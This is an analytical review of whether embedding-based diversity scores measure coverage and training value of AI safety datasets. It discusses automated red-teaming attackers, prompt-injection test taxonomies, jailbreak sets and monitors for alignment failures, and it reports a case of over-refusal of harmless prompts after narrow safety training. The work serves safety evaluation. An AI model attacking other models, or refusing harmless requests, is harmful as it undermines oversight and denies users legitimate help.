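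It may be more efficient to show people random pairs of prompts and ask whether both make the same request. If one pair in 200 does, the dataset has about 200 effective requests. The order-2 Vendi Score, computed without the diagonal of its similarity matrix, is meant to estimate the same number from embeddings. About 5,000 pairs would give a rough estimate. Judging each pair once would cost $280 at the 5.6 cents per judgment that Tevet and Berant paid, although experts would charge far more.

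Comparing people's answers with the cosine similarities of the same pairs would also show where the embedding model places two wordings of the same request far apart, or two different requests close together.

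## Can a score show that a safety dataset covers the risks?

Suppose a safety dataset has 1,000 prompts on 20 harm topics. One topic has only five prompts, and the other 19 are about equally common. As in earlier examples, prompts on the same topic have identical embeddings and different topics are unrelated. Deleting the five prompts removes one of the 20 harms from the dataset but only lowers the Vendi Score from 19.3 to 19.0.

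| Score | All 20 topics | Without the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, order 0.1 | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Vendi Score, order 2 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Topics covered | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Order 0.1 gives the clearest signal. But low orders also count rewordings as new texts, so a fall of this size would be hard to notice on real prompts.

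A dataset that omits a topic can score higher than one that covers them all. If a dataset covers all 20 topics but has 7% of its prompts in each of ten topics and 3% in each of the other ten, its Vendi Score is 18.4. The dataset that omits one topic and spreads its prompts evenly over the other 19 scores 19.0.

The scores use only the similarities between prompts, so they contain no information about what the prompts are about. A developer could replace every prompt about self-harm with a question about gardening, and the score would stay the same as long as gardening was unrelated to the other topics. Replacing the five prompts on the twentieth topic with five garbled ones, unrelated to one another and to everything else, raises the Vendi Score from 19.3 to 19.5. With 50 garbled prompts and 950 spread over the other 19 topics, the score is 24.3.

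### Diversity as a training reward

This matters most when a developer trains a model to raise the score. In automated red-teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes test prompts for another (the target). Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the target gives an unsafe response. The attacker can keep repeating one kind of prompt that works, so developers also measure diversity. They usually use the mean cosine similarity between prompts and Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping wording.

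Some developers report these numbers without using them as a training reward. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded attackers for well-formatted, successful prompts and measured the mean cosine separately for each goal on a fixed list. They point out that without such a list, it is unclear how many goals an attacker pursues. An attacker trained with a general content-safety classifier might learn only to provoke profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other harms.

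Other red-teaming methods put diversity into the reward. Curiosity-driven red teaming, a 2024 method, added terms for Self-BLEU and cosine similarity, and several later methods built on it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* gives the usual form of the cosine term, which adds up a new prompt's cosines with earlier prompts and reverses the sign. Like mean pairwise distance, this term barely penalizes copying when the earlier prompts are varied. If the attacker has already written prompts on 20 equally common, unrelated topics, an exact copy of one of them has an average cosine of 0.05 with the earlier prompts. A prompt on a new topic and a nonsensical prompt both average 0, which is only slightly better than the copy.

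Comparing each new prompt only with its nearest neighbours solves the problem of copies, but nonsense can still score well because it has no near neighbours. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *RedTopic*. They warn that an attacker trained this way may collapse into meaningless output, so they add a separate reward for prompts that a classifier recognizes as normal language. Curiosity-driven red teaming has a similar term. These terms can discourage garbled prompts, but not coherent prompts that are off-topic or change only the wording.

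Ding and colleagues used sets of existing red-teaming prompts to test whether sentence embeddings respond to topic or to wording. In three sets, the prompts shared one template but covered many harmful topics. In three others, the templates varied but the topic was always the same. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each prompt and its nearest neighbours. The many-topic sets scored between 0.21 and 0.27. The single-topic sets scored 0.26, 0.49 and 0.50, so two of them appeared about twice as diverse as the many-topic sets.

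They then compared attackers they had trained with different rewards. The table shows results for successful prompts against GPT-4o. For the topic score, they used the same formula with embeddings from Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content.

| Attacker | Diversity in the reward | Sentence score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | None | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| CRT (curiosity-driven) | Words and sentences | 0.45 | 0.010 |
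| DiveR-CT | Words and sentences | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| CALM | Novelty of words | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | Words, sentences and topics | 0.52 | 0.139 |

The three earlier diversity rewards came with much higher sentence scores but lower topic scores than RFT, which has no diversity reward. RFT's prompts were mostly about hackers, and CALM's were mostly about assassins. The topic scores of all three methods were lower than RFT's on three of the seven targets, higher on two, and mixed on the other two.

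The topic score is an average cosine, so it has the weaknesses of other embedding-based scores. Ding and colleagues chose Llama Guard partly because its scores separated the many-topic sets from the single-topic ones, while the two groups' scores overlapped with two other safety classifiers. Counting successful prompts in 12 standard harm categories gives better evidence. By that count, Ding and colleagues' method spread its prompts more evenly than the other attackers that choose their own topics, with 21% higher entropy.

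*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* counts categories too, using a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 prompt styles. A cell counts as covered if at least one prompt falls in it. The seed prompts, from AdvBench (the test with many near-duplicates) and another safety dataset, covered 11% to 13% of the 154 cells on three target models. An attacker trained with no diversity term covered 58% to 68%, and one that considered only embedding diversity covered 74% to 80%. The paper's method, which rewards the attacker for prompts that fit an assigned cell, covered 96% to 98%.

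That last figure is unsurprising, because the same grid was used for training and for measuring success. As a check, the researchers had a second language model relabel the styles. The method's combined score for quality and coverage fell by 2% to 10%, but it still beat the alternatives. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one model's labels, although it still depends on the choice of categories.

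The same results also offer some support for embedding rewards. The attacker rewarded for embedding diversity covered more cells than the one without that reward, although the two also used different learning algorithms. Ding and colleagues also keep the word and sentence scores, but only to enforce a minimum. The main reward shrinks if the combined score falls below 0.4, and raising the score above 0.4 doesn't increase the reward.

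Attackers trained without a diversity reward can produce increasingly similar prompts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers in three runs, rewarding only success. Each attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava averaged the cosine distances between prompts for the same request. After 24 updates, the average had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while success rates had risen sharply. Because this is a ratio of distances under one embedding model, any constant component shared by the embeddings largely cancels out. The experiment included no run with a diversity reward, so it doesn't show that adding one would have prevented the narrowing.

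A fall in the embedding distance between prompts is therefore a useful sign that they are becoming repetitive. A rise is much weaker evidence that they cover new risks, because new wording and nonsense can also increase the distance.

### Counting categories instead

An alternative is to label each prompt and count the labels. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests of prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It classifies each successful test by its consequence, its method and the source that carried the instruction, and defines two indices for each of these three properties.

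One measure of how evenly a dataset covers its categories is the entropy of the category shares divided by its maximum, which is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every prompt is in the same category. Another, the Gini–Simpson index, is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. The Vendi Score is based on the same entropy, and the Gini–Simpson index corresponds to mean pairwise distance. But the category measures use groupings made by people or a language model, while the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance use similarities computed from an embedding model.

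He and colleagues reported the indices for consequences and methods, using four attacker models. Method diversity was nearly the same for all four, with Gini–Simpson values of 0.66 to 0.68. Consequence diversity ranged from 0.475 to 0.736, equivalent to between 1.9 and 3.8 equally common consequences. A single score for overall diversity would not have shown that the models differed in the diversity of consequences rather than methods.

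But these indices can hide a missing category too. In the example with 20 harm topics, deleting the twentieth lowers the normalized entropy from 0.988 to 0.983 and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.949 to 0.948. A developer would need to see the count for each category, or at least the number of empty categories. He et al. also report a similar count, the number of distinct combinations of consequence, method and source among successful tests. One version of their system found 24 combinations and another found 81, though the first succeeded slightly more often.

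Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, directly compared category counts with embedding scores in a study of prompt injection. They used a published taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and measured coverage as the share of these with at least one successful prompt. Because their system writes a prompt for every sub-technique, high coverage might only reflect how they generated the prompts, so they also computed mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score, which don't use the taxonomy.

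They took precautions that many comparisons lack. They used equal sample sizes, replaced each prompt's goal and any names with placeholders, and instructed the embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. The table shows averages for samples of 98 successful prompts from each of six automated attackers.

| Attacker | Techniques | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
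|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AUTOPI, single pass | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| CtH | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AUTOPI, from one starting prompt | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The two approaches agree only partly. AUTOPI's full search ranks first or ties for first on all three measures. But the attacker with the fewest techniques has the third-highest Vendi Score, and AutoDojo has the lowest despite using more techniques than two of the others. The number of techniques has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with Vendi Score and 0.7 with mean pairwise distance. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only six attackers.

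Changing the embedding model changed the ranking. With a second model and no instruction, PIMiner scored highest on both embedding measures, ahead of AUTOPI's full search. The two approaches agreed better on a harder sample of 132 prompts, where the full search and the single pass led on techniques, distance and Vendi Score, whichever embedding model Damianakis and Psounis used.

Category counts can also mislead when a prompt can have more than one label. On a second benchmark, with samples of only eight prompts, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AUTOPI's full search covered 8.8, yet AUTOPI's prompts were further apart in embedding space. PIMiner's prompts averaged 5.2 technique labels each, and AUTOPI's averaged 1.6. In an extreme case, 98 prompts identical apart from their goals covered five techniques but had a Vendi Score of 1.0. A coverage figure is easier to interpret alongside the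 average number of labels per prompt.

### Risks that are not on the list

To reduce circularity, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every prompt without showing it which attacker wrote the prompt or which sub-technique was intended. On one benchmark, the model gave 73% of 132 successful AUTOPI prompts the intended label, which is good evidence that most of them used the intended sub-technique. However, the labels came from the same taxonomy as the intended sub-techniques, so a technique missing from it could not add to any attacker's coverage.

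Lists of harms have the same limitation, and many safety benchmarks don't include one. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) explicitly specified their risks. They recommend that each benchmark document which risks it covers and which it leaves out. To calculate coverage for the other 66%, a reader would first have to work out what each benchmark was meant to cover.

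Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks they tested. They found that 170 (81%) tested known risks with predetermined prompts, while 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks. Five tested problems well documented in other areas of machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, and only two looked for risks nobody had foreseen.

A dataset can include every item on a developer's lists and still miss combinations of those items. For example, ten harms and 14 languages make 140 combinations, but a dataset could include every harm and every language while covering only 14 of them.

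Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found gaps of this kind by checking each language in a collection separately. They audited 20 datasets for coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. Some datasets covered more than one of these languages, but none had native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Datasets outside the audit may cover these harms, but counting the total languages and harms in the collection would not have revealed the gap.

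Translations can make such a gap harder to spot. Onuoha and colleagues found that some text described as native-authored had been machine-translated from English. In one project, the same process produced Swahili text that comfortably met the project's standard for translation quality and Hausa text that fell below it. Adding either text could still raise a diversity score. Onuoha and colleagues also found that apparently separate datasets sometimes contained the same texts with new labels, so adding up dataset sizes overstated the amount of independent material.

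### A map of five benchmarks

Researchers can also look for gaps without a list of risks, by grouping embeddings and checking which groups each dataset covers. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* for five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate. They embedded the prompts, projected them onto a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into six clusters. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in a cluster about privacy, and WildGuardMix's in one about self-harm. The researchers interpret the six clusters as distinct harm categories that the benchmarks cover unevenly.

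Their main evidence that the clusters are real is a silhouette score of 0.47. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. When b is larger than a, the silhouette is 1 − a/b. The silhouette is close to 1 for a prompt deep inside a tight, isolated cluster and 0 for one midway between two clusters. A silhouette of 0.47 means a is a little over half of b.

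This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Points spread evenly over a square have no clusters, yet cutting the square into quarters gives an average silhouette of about 0.4. Bennion and colleagues also tried two embedding models, two projection methods, two distance measures and several settings, then chose a combination that ran quickly and had one of the highest silhouettes. Choosing this way tends to favour maps that look well separated, whether or not the original embeddings are.

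The projection is also a problem, because no flat map can preserve all the distances between embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. Their projection method, UMAP, is designed to keep near neighbours together, but as they acknowledge, it can distort distances. The silhouette score was computed on the map, so it could be much lower in the original space. Computing it there as well, and repeating the procedure on data with no clusters, would show how much of the 0.47 came from the method.

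Prompt length could also explain the clusters. AEGIS, BeaverTails and AILuminate have short prompts, with medians between 55 and 136 characters, while GretelAI and WildGuardMix have medians of over 700. These last two datasets are the ones that stood out on the map, so their separation could partly reflect the length and format of their prompts. Bennion and colleagues discuss length as a possible confounder but did not repeat the analysis with prompts of matched length.

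Bennion and colleagues named the clusters by giving GPT-4 four prompts from each and asking it to choose a label from an existing list, the AEGIS taxonomy, which belongs to one of the five datasets. GPT-4 could answer "Other" but never did. Clustering also wouldn't reveal a harm missing from all five datasets, because it can only group the prompts they contain. The study is a reasonable way to find differences between benchmarks that are worth checking by hand, but it doesn't establish that there are six kinds of harm or that the benchmarks jointly cover them.

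### Coverage of a reference set

Coverage can also be measured against a collection of texts rather than a list. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) compares a dataset with a reference set and scores its fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is high when the dataset's texts are close to something in the reference. Diversity, as the paper defines it, is high when the dataset also spreads its texts over the reference in the right proportions.

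They first summarize each dataset as a set of points with weights, usually cluster centres and the share of texts in each. Let N be the average distance from the dataset's points to their nearest reference points. Let W be the average distance that the weights would have to move to turn the dataset into the reference in the cheapest possible way (the Wasserstein distance). W is at least as large as N, because every reference point now has to receive its full share. Let S be the average distance between two random points in the reference. Then

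fidelity = exp(−N/S)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/S)

The table applies these formulas to a reference set with 20 equally common, unrelated harm topics. In the last row, 50 of the dataset's 1,000 prompts are nonsensical, and each of these is unrelated to everything else.

| Dataset | Vendi Score | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 topics | 20.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19 topics | 19.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
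| 19 topics and 5% nonsense | 24.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With one topic missing, 5% of the weight has to move, so diversity falls to 0.95. Unlike the Vendi Score, this number has a known maximum, so the developer can tell that something is missing. Adding nonsense returns diversity to 1.00 even though the twentieth topic is still missing, but it also lowers fidelity, so the overall result no longer improves. Diversity recovers because the nonsense is equally far from every reference topic, so moving it to the missing one takes it no farther than moving it to its nearest point. A developer therefore has to read both numbers, or their product, which is 0.95 in the last two rows.

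The reference set also determines how much each gap lowers the score. If the twentieth topic makes up only 0.5% of the reference, leaving it out lowers diversity only to 0.995. Real conversations would be a natural choice of reference, but serious harms may be very rare in them. Yu and colleagues put the prevalence of self-harm in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, at 0.05%. With such a reference, a dataset with no prompts on self-harm could score about 0.9995. Giving each risk equal weight would avoid this, but someone would then have to list the risks and find examples of each.

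Calculating a score also requires an embedding model and, usually, a clustering method. If the model places two harms close together, or the clustering merges them, a dataset that contains only one can appear to cover both. Wang and colleagues tested their measures on research papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics, and on synthetic mathematics problems. They report that the measures distinguished low fidelity from low diversity. However, these were not safety data, and a topic label is easier to check than the intent behind a request.

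The individual distances may be more useful than either summary for finding gaps. A developer could take each prompt in the reference set, find its nearest neighbour in the dataset, and read the cases where the neighbour is far away. This would reveal a missing harm even if it made up only 0.05% of the reference set. The developer would also need to read some of the close matches, in case they share a subject but not an intent.

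## Do higher scores predict better-trained models?

Developers often want diverse training data because they expect it to produce a better model. If a diversity score could predict a model's performance, they could compare datasets without training a model on each one. But predicting performance is a separate test from the earlier ones. A score can correlate with performance because it measures some other property of the data, as Su and colleagues point out. It can also measure real diversity that doesn't help. For example, adding recipes to a set of refusals makes the set more diverse, but it won't teach a model to refuse more kinds of harmful request.

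### Fifty-three instruction datasets

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 11 existing diversity scores and a new one, NovelSum, predict the results of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, mostly by sampling from one pool of about 396,000 chatbot conversations in different ways, such as choosing examples that were far apart or sampling evenly from clusters. They trained Llama-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 judge the resulting models' answers on two standard tests. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

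The table shows how strongly some of the scores correlated with performance. Each figure is the average of an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation.

| Score | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster Inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility Location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
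| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

Facility Location measures how close each text in the pool is to its nearest text in the dataset. Its correlation with the trained model's performance almost disappeared when both the embeddings and the model to train came from Qwen.

NovelSum adds up the "novelty" of every text in the dataset:

novelty of text i = sum over other texts j of (1/rank of j) × √(density around j) × (distance from i to j)

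The nearest text to i has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density around j is 1 divided by the average distance from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. (The printed formula uses the sum of those ten distances, which only rescales the score.)

Two sets of three texts show how the ranks affect NovelSum when density is ignored. In the first set, two texts are copies and the third is 0.8 away from both. In the second, each text is about 0.53 away from the other two. The mean pairwise distance is 0.53 in both sets, but NovelSum is 2.0 for the first and 2.4 for the second.

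The density term gives more weight to distances in crowded parts of the pool. Suppose two maths problems are 0.2 apart, in a region where the average neighbour distance is 0.04. The square root of the density is 5, so each problem has a novelty of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Two everyday requests that are 0.4 apart, in a region where the average neighbour distance is 0.25, each have a novelty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Yang and colleagues reason that maths and code problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things.

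That reasoning may not apply to safety data, where a crowded region could contain many rewordings of one request. If the average neighbour distance in such a region were 0.01, two rewordings 0.06 apart would count for more than two everyday requests 0.25 apart.

The correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly half of the Llama datasets consisted of between one and 5,000 distinct examples, copied until there were 10,000. Training on such data works badly, so any score that detects the copies will correlate better with model performance.

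A stricter comparison uses only the five methods that chose distinct examples from the shared pool and have published average results. For Llama, NovelSum's rank correlation with performance across these five is 0.9, while the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance both have 0.1. For Qwen, NovelSum and mean pairwise distance both have 0.7. Five averages are too few to settle the matter, but they make NovelSum's advantage look less certain. (The Qwen Vendi Scores look unreliable. A random sample from the pool scores lower than equally large samples from each of its three sources, although a mixture should score at least as high as its least diverse source.)

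NovelSum is sensitive to its settings too. Using the density itself instead of its square root lowers the Llama correlation to 0.76, and ignoring the ranks lowers it to 0.55. If Yang and colleagues chose the settings after seeing the Llama results, the Qwen correlation is the fairer estimate.

The researchers also used NovelSum to select data, repeatedly adding the example with the most novelty. The resulting Llama model won 78.1% of comparisons on one test, against 75.5% for random selection, and the method performed best overall of the six compared. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the data on purpose. But the selected data also had the highest mean pairwise distance, Vendi Score and Cluster Inertia of all the Llama datasets, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of diversity helped.

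### Measuring what an example teaches

A maths problem about trains can require the same method as one about bakeries and a completely different method from another about trains. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tried to capture such differences in method by replacing text embeddings with gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each of a model's parameters, and together these numbers show how to adjust the parameters to make the example's answer more likely. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also improves the model on the other, by an amount roughly proportional to the inner product of the two gradients.

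G-Vendi scales each gradient to length 1, compresses it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products, and then applies the usual Vendi formula. The gradients come from a small existing model with half a billion parameters, so computing the score requires no training.

To test this, Jung and colleagues had one language model generate 1.5 million maths problems with solutions, and another generate 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes and trained models on them in more than 300 runs. They tested the models on seven benchmarks per task that differed from the data behind the training examples. The table shows rank correlations with performance on those benchmarks.

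| Score | Maths | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The embedding scores predicted model performance reasonably well, especially on language inference. But random subsets of the pool all had similar diversity, so the researchers widened the range by building some subsets from close neighbours and others from evenly sampled clusters. A correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence that the scores can identify the better of two similar datasets.

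In another experiment, the dataset with the higher embedding score produced the worse model. Jung and colleagues generated one set of maths problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first set had more kinds of reasoning, and the second had more topics and phrasings. The table shows averages for samples of 10,000 problems.

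| Dataset | Performance on unseen benchmarks | G-Vendi | Vendi Score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many seeds, few personas | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few seeds, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

With 50,000 problems, the performance gap was even larger, and the two embedding scores were nearly equal. A developer who chose the dataset with the higher embedding score would have trained a much worse model. The same could easily happen with safety data if a generator varies the character and setting around each harmful request but not the request itself.

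Diversity also mattered less when the test problems resembled the seed problems. On those tests, very low diversity hurt performance, but beyond a certain point more diversity didn't reliably help, and dataset size mattered more. But on unseen benchmarks, training on 10,000 diverse examples often worked better than training on 100,000 less diverse ones.

Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from different sources, because they found the strong correlation only after controlling for quality. The score also depends on the model that supplies the gradients. The correlation on the subsets of 10,000 maths problems fell from 0.90 to 0.77 when they used a version of that model without instruction tuning. Safety data could pose a further problem, because a gradient depends on the answer as well as the prompt. If a dataset answers every harmful request with the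 same sentence, the gradients may be similar even when the requests differ.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) varied how many problem-solving strategies a model used to write its own training data. The best models tended to be trained on data with higher embedding-based Vendi Scores, but performance did not rise steadily with the score.

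### Length as a rival explanation

*Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also found that gradients predicted performance better than embeddings. Its measure, log-determinant distance, is the per-example gap between a dataset's log-determinant and that of vectors spread at random in all directions, so a smaller distance means more diversity. Across nine instruction datasets, the distance computed from gradients had a correlation of −0.85 with the quality of the trained models. The distance was not a useful predictor when computed from either of the two kinds of text embedding tested.

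With only nine datasets, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.43 to −0.97. The datasets also came from different sources, and some contained more complex instructions or responses from stronger language models. Either of these could improve a model regardless of diversity.

They then selected 10,000 of 50,000 examples in Alpaca, an instruction dataset with a lot of redundancy, and trained a model on each selection. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

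| Selection | Win rate | Average answer length (tokens) | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 90 | 21.6 |
| Diverse embeddings | 20% | 88 | 22.9 |
| Diverse gradients | 26% | 104 | 21.7 |
| Longest responses | 39% | 152 | 23.4 |
| Longest responses and diverse gradients | 41% | 150 | 23.5 |
| All 50,000 examples | 21% | 91 | 23.0 |

Selecting the longest responses more than doubled the win rate of random selection and easily beat selecting for diversity. This is partly because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting for diverse gradients also led to longer answers than random selection did, so length may explain some of its gain too. On the other benchmarks, which don't rely on GPT-4's preferences, selecting for diverse gradients scored almost the same as random selection. On UltraChat, a more diverse dataset, it raised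 the win rate only from 57% to 58%, while selecting the longest responses raised it to 64%.

Response length alone can produce a sizable correlation between diversity and performance. If diversity correlates with length at 0.7, and length correlates with performance at 0.8, then diversity will correlate with performance at 0.56 even if diversity itself has no effect. Yang and colleagues removed very short examples and fixed the number of examples, but they did not match the datasets on response length, and GPT-4 judged their models too.

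### Does diverse safety data protect better?

Studies of safety training rarely use embedding scores. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test. Training a model on ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals, so the researchers added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and compared ways of choosing the safety examples from the same collection. The table shows how often the trained models gave unsafe responses on SALAD-Bench, a separate safety test.

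| Selection | 100 examples | 150 | 350 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7% | 27.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Balanced across harm categories | 37.1% | 23.4% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| Balanced, most typical of each category | 28.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only | 31.4% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 6.3% |

Balancing the categories usually helped a little, but the intervals for random and balanced selection overlap at every size. Restricting the examples to clear refusals helped at least as much at most sizes. The "most typical" examples had the embeddings closest to their category's average, so they were probably less varied than a random choice from each category. They gave better protection with 100 examples and worse protection with 1,000. Perhaps a model first needs clear examples of each category and benefits from variety within categories only later. But Pham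 and colleagues made only one such selection at each size.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to refuse prompts from one red-teaming method and then tested it on prompts from the other methods. They measured diversity by grouping successful prompts with similar embeddings and counting the groups. The table shows how often each set of 1,024 prompts still produced unsafe responses.

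| Prompts used in training | Groups | GFN | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.8% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 92.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.9% | – | 0.5% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.1% | 4.8% | – | 83.2% |
| GFN | 18 | – | 3.0% | 0.3% | 22.5% |

The most diverse set gave the best protection, and training on it also cut the rate of unsafe responses to Jailbreak-R1's prompts to 0.6%. But the other sets don't follow this pattern. GFN's prompts formed the fewest groups, yet they protected better than Jailbreak-R1's or Rainbow Teaming's on every shared test set. The sets also differed in how often their prompts worked. Before training, about 94% of GFN's prompts produced unsafe responses, compared with 7% of Jailbreak-R1's, so GFN's set contained many more examples of behaviour that the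 model needed to unlearn. Kwon and colleagues' results therefore fit the idea that diversity helps, but its effect can't be separated from that of the prompts' success rate.

Other studies give similarly mixed results:

- *SafeSwitch* (2025) trained a component that produces refusals on one of two safety benchmarks. The version trained on SORRY-Bench coped better with unfamiliar requests, which the paper attributes to that benchmark's wider variety. The two benchmarks may also differ in difficulty.
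- *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared training data from one language model with data from several. Data from a single small model led to more harmful outputs in two of the models tested, but the overall effect on safety was less clear than the effect on vocabulary.

Classifiers that flag unsafe conversations can also miss kinds of failure that their training data leave out. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) excluded seven kinds of failure from the training data, and the classifiers often failed to flag them. Adding detectors for conversations unlike the training data raised the share caught from 39% to 45%.

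There is less evidence about preference models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer. Wang and colleagues scored four preference datasets and found them more diverse than instruction datasets, but they did not test whether more diverse training data makes a preference model more accurate.

### Refusing everything

A model can do well on unseen harmful requests by refusing too much. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. After this narrow training, unsafe responses across a broader range of harms fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. An experiment on diversity therefore has to test harmless requests too, because otherwise the dataset that makes the model most cautious may score best.

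Relevant examples can reduce over-refusal more than varied ones do. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built around phrases from the harmful training data. The 248 examples led to much less over-refusal, although the general instructions almost certainly covered more subjects.

The form of the response also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on safety responses that contained a refusal statement, an explanation, or both. Explanations alone led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. If a more diverse dataset also contained more explanations, a researcher could mistake the effect of the explanations for a benefit of diversity.

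### What a clean experiment would need

A clean experiment would give every model the same number of safety examples, the same number of training steps and the same ratio of harmful to harmless requests. The examples would come from one source, with responses of similar length and form. Researchers would also match the sets of prompts for difficulty, for instance by checking how often the model refuses each set before training. They would then vary diversity over several levels, repeat each level with different examples, and test the models on unseen harms and harmless requests.

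Some studies show that such controls are practical. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared two models that had the same amount of safety training and differed only in training method. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) fixed the ratio of harmless to harmful examples at two to one and drew every refusal from the same 20 templates, so that only the choice of adversarial prompts varied.

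Varying topics and wording separately would also help. A researcher could build four sets of 1,000 harmful requests, covering either 10 or 40 topics in either plain or varied wording. Adding topics and varying the wording would probably both raise an embedding score. If only the extra topics improved a trained model's refusal of unseen harms, a higher score would be a poor guide to training value unless the developer knew what had raised it.

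None of these studies meets all the conditions. Pham and colleagues come closest for safety data. They used datasets of fixed size from a shared source and tested both harmful and harmless requests, but they varied harm categories instead of an embedding score. Jung and colleagues varied embedding diversity directly and on a much larger scale, but for maths and natural language inference.
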